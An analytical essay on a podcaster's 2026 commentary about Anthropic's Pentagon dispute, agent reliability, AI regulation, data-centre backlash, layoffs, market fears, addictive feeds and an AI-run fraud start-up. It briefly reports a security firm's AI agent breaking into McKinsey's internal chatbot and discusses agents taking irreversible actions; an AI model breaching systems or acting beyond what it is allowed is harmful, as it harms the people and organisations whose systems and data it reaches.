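Kantrowitz and then Roy discussed the quarrel as publicity. Roy said his first thought had been "this is gold". He thought Anthropic could present itself as the good guys, against mass surveillance and killer robots, and that attacks from Pentagon officials would only help. But he said Anthropic had just raised a giant funding round and didn't need the marketing. Kantrowitz thought that with so much competition, even a little marketing helped. According to figures from Anthropic that he read out later, paid subscriptions had more than doubled since October, and Claude had set a new record for sign-ups every day that week. The growth had begun well before the quarrel, so it is hard to tell how much the quarrel added.

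Roy was right that the disputed uses were hypothetical, but contracts largely deal with things that haven't happened yet, and a supplier that agrees to every lawful use has little room to object when a disputed one arises. In his public refusal, Amodei also pointed out that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Limiting the contract to lawful uses would therefore not have ruled out the surveillance he was worried about.

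Anthropic also knew that refusing could be expensive. Before the deadline, Pentagon officials had been asking defence contractors how much they relied on Claude, in preparation for naming Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon later gave it that label, and OpenAI took the deal. Anthropic had put business at risk over a principle, as Roy says a sincere company would, although a company interested only in its image might have done the same if it expected to win more customers than it lost. Roy was speaking before the Pentagon applied the label, and Kantrowitz, who was just as alert to the publicity, twice said he thought Amodei meant it.

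Roy said that China or other countries would develop autonomous weapons anyway, so the weapons would become standard unless a global agreement banned them. The labs defend building powerful models with a very similar argument, though Roy doesn't discuss the resemblance. If a rival's likely behaviour is a good reason for America to build weapons that Roy finds awful, it is at least a possible reason for Anthropic to build a model that Amodei finds frightening.

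Near the end of the discussion, Roy asked whether labs should police uses of their products such as AI companions and erotica, and was inclined to think they should. He compared the problem to Facebook's long struggles over what to allow on its site, and expected it to get messier.

### Can the agents be controlled?

Another of Roy's objections came from his own work. Businesses buy AI agents on the assumption that someone can control them, and Anthropic sells agents. Roy found it "weird" that Amodei was implying, in the argument over weapons, that agents might not be controllable. He wondered whether he could then rely on them in his daily work.

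Kantrowitz asked whether there wasn't a difference between Claude's coding tool introducing a bug on a website, which somebody can fix, and a military operation in which people get killed. Roy granted that the scale was terrifying but said the underlying technology was the same. He said that at some point, as with self-driving cars, people would have to decide whether autonomy was predictable enough. Kantrowitz replied that he would happily ride in a Waymo driverless taxi that performed well on, he guessed, 99.7 per cent of trips, but he wouldn't give it a gun and let it make arrests, and Roy conceded the point.

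Kantrowitz guessed that an agent might be right 99.7 per cent of the time, which means three mistakes in a thousand decisions. On a website those mistakes would be annoying bugs, but with a weapon they could be three people wrongly killed. A company can therefore sensibly sell the same system for websites and refuse to sell it for weapons, without claiming that nobody can control it.

Before he conceded, Roy had also asked whether Anthropic was afraid that the weapons would go haywire or that the Pentagon would use them for something nefarious. Amodei had largely answered this in his statement. He wrote that today's systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but allowed that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He objected to surveillance because of what a government could do with a system that worked well.

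Roy's complaint still has some force in ordinary business, where agents can also take irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending money. But it fits poorly with his view that the dispute was excellent marketing. If Amodei's stand made corporate customers wonder whether they could trust Claude, then it helped Anthropic's reputation while raising doubts about its main product. Anthropic might have judged that trade-off worthwhile, or Amodei might simply have been saying what he thought about the technology.

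### Asking for rules

A lab that is afraid to stop alone can ask the government to slow everyone down. Critics such as Sacks see Anthropic's requests as a way to shut out rivals. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (late September 2026) asks what the two companies had to gain from warning that their own systems could endanger humanity, and describes them as trying to shape how AI is controlled. Roy is not known to have commented on regulation as a way to shut out competitors.

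A lab that fears AI and a lab that wants to hold back its rivals might both ask for regulation, so the request alone doesn't reveal the motive. The details of the rules are more informative. A testing requirement that costs every company $10 million barely affects a lab worth hundreds of billions but could bankrupt a start-up. If the requirement covers the leading labs and exempts start-ups, as Amodei says he prefers, it is harder to call it a barrier to small rivals, though each leading lab might still welcome rules that slowed the others.

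In June the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. According to The Artificial Intelligence Show, a podcast, this was the first time Washington had in effect switched off a leading model. Mythos later returned for a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was first released under a government programme that limited who could use it. Episode notes listed with *The Era of AI Mass Intelligence Arrives* call this an "emerging ad hoc licensing regime". Roy's views on the withdrawal and on Mythos's return are unknown, and no comments he made in the autumn about the labs' sincerity have come to light.

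If Anthropic had been using fear to get regulation that suited it, this was a poor result, since it lost a product in the month it was promoting itself to investors. That doesn't rule out a cynical plan that went wrong. The restrictions also held back Anthropic and its main American rival at about the same time, which no lab could have done by pausing alone. But they limited who could use the models, and a lab can keep training a model it isn't allowed to sell.

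## The nearer harms Roy worries about

Most of what worries Roy about AI could happen even if no model escaped human control. In the spring of 2026 he talked about anger at data centres, a government that punishes a supplier, layoffs, fragile share prices, and products that hook or deceive people. He is not known to have said that any of these matters more than the risk of extinction, so listeners can only infer that ranking from the time he spends on them. His adjectives don't reliably show how serious he considers a harm, since he applied "terrifying" both to a threat against Anthropic's business and to a weight-loss start-up, and in March he called Apple's plans for Siri "horrifying".

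### Anger at data centres

In April, according to StationLM's transcript, Kantrowitz brought up an attack in Indianapolis. Someone had fired more than a dozen bullets at city councillor Ron Gibson's home and left a note reading "no data centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son woke to the gunfire but were unhurt. On the morning of the recording, San Francisco police arrested a man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. That week, Maine lawmakers had approved the text of a bill to block new data centres until November 2027, which CNBC said would be the first statewide ban.

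Roy pointed out that Indianapolis had gained about 40 data centres in a few years, so people there felt the expansion more than most. He expected the anger to grow if energy prices kept rising or water ran short, because the effects would then be tangible. He said that Mythos sending an email is hard to picture, but a data centre is "a giant building being constructed in the middle of your town". He didn't want to use the word "target", but he plainly feared that data centres could become targets.

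Roy was worried about data centres before the attacks. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI Backlash Intensifies, Nvidia GTC Preview, Meta's Embarrassing Delay* (2026), recorded on 13 March, he called their rollout probably the worst part of the AI debate for the industry. Companies were asking towns for water and raising their electricity bills, and nobody could clearly explain what the towns would get in return. But he thought local resistance might do some good, because companies that can't build as fast as they want may have to run agents on less computing power, with smaller or open-source models. That would probably suit Writer, which has its own models.

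In April Roy also compared AI with social media, which he thought people had tried to regulate only after everyone was addicted to it. With AI, the opposition has arrived before most people have felt much benefit. Opponents can also target data centres, which a town council can turn down. Stratechery's *The Data Center Veto* points out that this need for permission gives ordinary people a kind of veto over AI.

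Roy's prediction has held up well. By September, Washington Week with The Atlantic's *Backlash against data centers unites Americans* (2026) was describing opposition to data centres as one of the few things a divided country agreed on. The introduction to a podcast episode, *Jasmine Sun on What the AI Industry Got Wrong*, says that people in the industry had spent years worrying about job losses and even human extinction, but had missed how much data centres would upset the public. Roy's explanation, that scarce water and energy would cause the anger, is less certain, since people can also oppose a data centre because of its noise or because they distrust its owners.

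### Punishing a supplier

Roy saw little substance in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over weapons and surveillance, but the threatened penalty bothered him. If the Pentagon labels a company a supply chain risk, the company can lose far more than its own military contract, because defence contractors may also have to stop using its products. On the 27 February episode of Big Technology Podcast, Roy called this political side of the dispute "almost more terrifying to me in the actual near term". He disliked the idea that a tit-for-tat fight on Twitter could derail a private business.

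He didn't say what it was more terrifying than, though he presumably meant the autonomous weapons he and Kantrowitz had just been discussing. This is the closest he comes to placing a nearer harm above a graver one. Even here he said "almost", limited the comparison to the near term, and didn't include extinction in it.

Kantrowitz mentioned another possible threat, that the government might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, which he said would be unprecedented. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that the Pentagon needs it. Kantrowitz acknowledged the Pentagon's reasonable concern that a supplier might refuse at a critical moment, but the Pentagon could have dealt with that by buying from someone else. Warning other companies away from Anthropic goes further,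 and it shows every supplier that it can lose more than the contract by refusing.

The Pentagon did apply the label, but Anthropic's sales kept growing, and by 29 May, according to Big Technology, it had passed OpenAI as the world's most valuable start-up. Roy overestimated the danger to Anthropic, which had plenty of other customers, but a smaller company that depended on defence contractors might have had to give in.

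### Jobs

Roy's first reaction to the 4,000 layoffs at Block was that blaming AI "feels like a cop out". The company had grown quickly during the pandemic, but its growth had since slowed and its shares were down about 75 per cent. The shares rose 14 per cent after the announcement, so Jack Dorsey had a good reason to talk about AI whether or not it had replaced anyone.

Kantrowitz was more worried. He read out a message from someone who had worked with Dorsey and expected the news to "cascade hard" as other chief executives wondered whether they were carrying dead weight. Roy replied that nobody had complained when technology companies doubled or tripled their hiring because of pandemic sales. He knew many people in the industry who earned a lot for little work, and thought the cuts were close to a natural business cycle. He was "not too doomer about it", but added that this might be short-sighted.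 He said getting laid off was sad, but he found it hard to feel very sorry for an industry that had done so much better than others for so long.

On 13 March Roy said there was no doubt that AI would disrupt jobs, but that this would take a long time, and he again wondered if he was being optimistic. He also criticised employers who rushed. Amazon had just summoned engineers to discuss a series of outages, some linked to AI coding tools, and Roy contrasted this with Dorsey's confidence that AI could do the work of the people he had let go. Roy thought companies were forcing staff to use the tools without teaching them how. When the hosts discussed a security firm whose AI agent had broken into McKinsey's internal chatbot within two hours, Roy, typically, saw a source of new security jobs.

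By May his view had shifted a little. In *The Unlikely Anthropic & SpaceX Marriage, OpenAI Trial Revelations* (2026), Kantrowitz asked whether AI was behind a 14 per cent cut at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, or whether that was "just cope". "Both," Roy said. He still thought the companies were bloated, and that AI had not yet made businesses more productive overall, because few of them used it widely for anything except coding. But when Kantrowitz pressed him, he said the layoffs were mostly about "preparing for an AI future". That explanation is more worrying than overhiring, because it means people can lose their jobs before AI can do them, if their bosses expect it soon will.

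Studies of young workers partly support his calm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In Canada, however, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused at least part of the decline there.

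Both results fit Roy's expectation of slow disruption better than they fit sudden mass unemployment. But the American result is a rather poor match for his account of who gets hurt. He was thinking of well-paid staff at bloated companies, whereas a 23-year-old who can't find a first job never benefited from the good years.

Roy's own historical comparison isn't very comforting either. In May he said that AI's effect on office work was not significantly different from what factory automation and outsourcing to China did to American blue-collar workers in the 2000s, and that the story was louder only because it was happening to knowledge workers. *The China Shock* (2016), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, found that wages and employment in the places most exposed to Chinese imports stayed depressed for at least a decade. If AI has a similar effect on offices, many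 of the people who lose their jobs may not recover even if the economy as a whole does.

### The Citrini scenario

In February a firm called Citrini Research published an imaginary account of a "global intelligence crisis" in 2028, and technology shares fell. In Kantrowitz's summary on the 27 February episode, companies lay off office workers because AI can do their work, and those workers can no longer pay their mortgages. Consumers get AI agents that cancel forgotten subscriptions and dispute fees, and anyone can build a delivery app, so businesses that rely on their customers' inertia lose money too. Spending and growth fall, and the private equity investments that depend on them collapse. Former office workers compete for manual jobs until there aren't enough of those either.

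In this story AI works extremely well, and the damage comes from where the money goes. If a company replaces staff who cost $100 million a year with software that costs $10 million, the staff lose $100 million in income and the company gains $90 million. If competition forces the company to pass that gain on through lower prices, its customers have $90 million more to spend on other things, which pays for other people's jobs. If the gain goes to wealthy shareholders who spend little of it, shops and restaurants lose customers and lay off their own staff. Citrini's spiral requires something like the second case to happen across much of the economy, too quickly for new businesses to grow.

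Roy found the Citrini piece interesting and its story consistent, but he doubted the details. He is no fan of DoorDash, yet he thought it would be among the hardest companies to displace because it runs a marketplace and depends on people to deliver the food. He liked the idea of an agent that cancelled his unused streaming services, and said that if the American economy really depended on people forgetting to do that, it was more terrifying than the collapse. Kantrowitz also mentioned speculation that Citrini had bet against some of the companies whose shares fell. Roy is usually quick to question people's motives, but this time he discussed the argument instead.

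Roy thought investors were using the essay as an excuse for the sell-off. In his view, shares had risen for so long that holders no longer believed the prices, and they sold at the first scare. This is plausible, but we can't tell why people sold from the fall in prices alone. If investors were worried only about valuations, the most expensive shares should have fallen furthest, whatever the companies' business. If the companies the essay singled out fell furthest, at least some investors took its story seriously.

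Roy's own market worry is nearly the opposite of Citrini's. In late March, on Big Technology Podcast's *Why OpenAI Killed Sora, Did Apple Just Save Siri?, Meta's Big Loss* (2026), he said that much of the AI boom rested on circular financing. In February, for example, Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to expand its contract for Amazon's computing services by $100 billion over eight years. Part of Amazon's investment may therefore come back to it as sales. Such deals make everyone look successful while money is plentiful, but if one of the big companies gets into trouble, its partners can lose an investor and a customer at once.

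By May he had become more sceptical about the demand behind these deals. He said companies had let their staff use as many tokens as they liked for months, and the industry was now assuming that this growth would continue once companies started checking the bills. Big Technology's topic list for 29 May includes the circular investment problem and an estimate that only 18 per cent of tokens go on work that ships, but it doesn't record what Roy said about either. Roy seems less concerned about the crash Citrini imagined, caused by AI doing everything its makers promised, than about investors having paid for demand that won't arrive.

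### What happened to the photographers

Roy's main reason for doubting Citrini's spiral was a statistic he had seen about professional photographers. He said easy photography had created huge new demand for professional-quality pictures, including from people who would never have cared before, even though people had expected digital cameras, and then phones, to wipe out the profession. He called this an example of Jevons paradox, the observation that making something cheaper to use can increase the total amount that people use. Kantrowitz agreed, and cited a rebuttal from the investment firm Citadel showing that job postings for software developers were growing faster than postings overall.

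The example counts against the view that a cheaper tool must destroy the jobs of people who used the old one, but it is much weaker against a claim about AI in general. Jevons paradox predicts more photographs or more software, but whether people make them depends on what machines still can't do. A phone camera took over part of a photographer's work but couldn't plan a shoot or persuade a nervous family to relax, so people were still needed when demand grew. An AI system that could do nearly everything in an office might also do most of the new work that cheaper office work creates.

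It is also only one industry, and Roy looked at the part of it that did well. Kodak, which made its money from film, filed for bankruptcy in 2012. A better test would compare earnings and the number of jobs across many occupations after a new tool arrived, including occupations that disappeared. Even that would be of limited use if AI turns out to be far more general than earlier tools, as Citrini assumed and Roy did not.

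Roy added the caveat that phone cameras had also helped to create social media, and he called its effect on society "another question".

### Addictive feeds and AI companions

In late March a California court found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said their products had caused her anxiety and depression. It ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. American law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but she had sued over how the companies designed their products. Roy said he had been hoping for such a ruling for about ten years.

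Kantrowitz put Meta's argument to Roy, that teenagers' mental health is complicated and no single app is to blame. Roy thought there was "one culprit", the software that chooses what people see. In a Margins piece from around 2019, he had proposed that feeds show the newest posts first by default. He even blamed Twitter's switch to an algorithmic feed in February 2016 for the state of world politics. A coincidence of dates is weak evidence for so large a claim, and Roy had conceded a little earlier that causation was very hard to prove in mental health.

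He is much less cautious here than when he talks about AI and jobs, although the feeds run on AI too. Two weeks before the verdict, he said that Instagram's recommendations were full of AI and that nobody complained about it. So by his own account, one of the worst harms from AI may have begun years before ChatGPT.

Roy's views on companion chatbots are less clear. The podcast discussed their risks on 13 February, but his contribution is unknown. Two weeks later he leaned towards making AI companies police such uses. When OpenAI shelved a planned erotic chatbot in late March, he called the decision "unquestionably the right choice". The Financial Times had reported concerns about unhealthy attachments and about children seeing sexual content, but Roy's stated reason was commercial. OpenAI was trying to sell to businesses, and he thought they wouldn't trust a company that had erotic chatbots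 "running around".

He then asked who should be liable when another company builds such a chatbot on OpenAI's model. Kantrowitz said the company that offers it to the public, and compared OpenAI to a firm that rents out computers. Roy noticed that the comparison is flawed because OpenAI's model is "actively generating new content", while a rented computer only stores or runs what the customer puts on it. He didn't say whether OpenAI should therefore be liable. He believes AI companies have some responsibility for how people use their products, but he hasn't worked out the limits of that responsibility.

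### Fraud by a very small company

Medvi, a start-up that sells weight-loss drugs online, raises the same problem. In April, The New York Times described it as a two-employee company on track for $1.8 billion in annual sales. Its founder had used AI to write the software, make the advertisements and answer customers. Critics then pointed to fake doctors and invented before-and-after photographs, and the newspaper added that Medvi had received a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration and faced a lawsuit over spam.

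Many of them concluded this was an ordinary scam with little to do with AI. Roy disagreed. He distrusted the sales figure, as he usually does, but found the story "actually terrifying" and truer than people admitted, because anyone could imagine doing the same thing. He pictured a drug dealer running a whole cartel with AI and some drones.

Deceptive advertising is much older than AI, but running it on this scale used to take a team. People had to write the copy, fake the pictures and deal with the customers, and any of them might have refused or gone to the authorities. Roy didn't say whether the companies whose tools Medvi used should be held responsible for any of it. Those companies would have had trouble spotting the fraud, since each task on its own looks like something an honest business would ask for.
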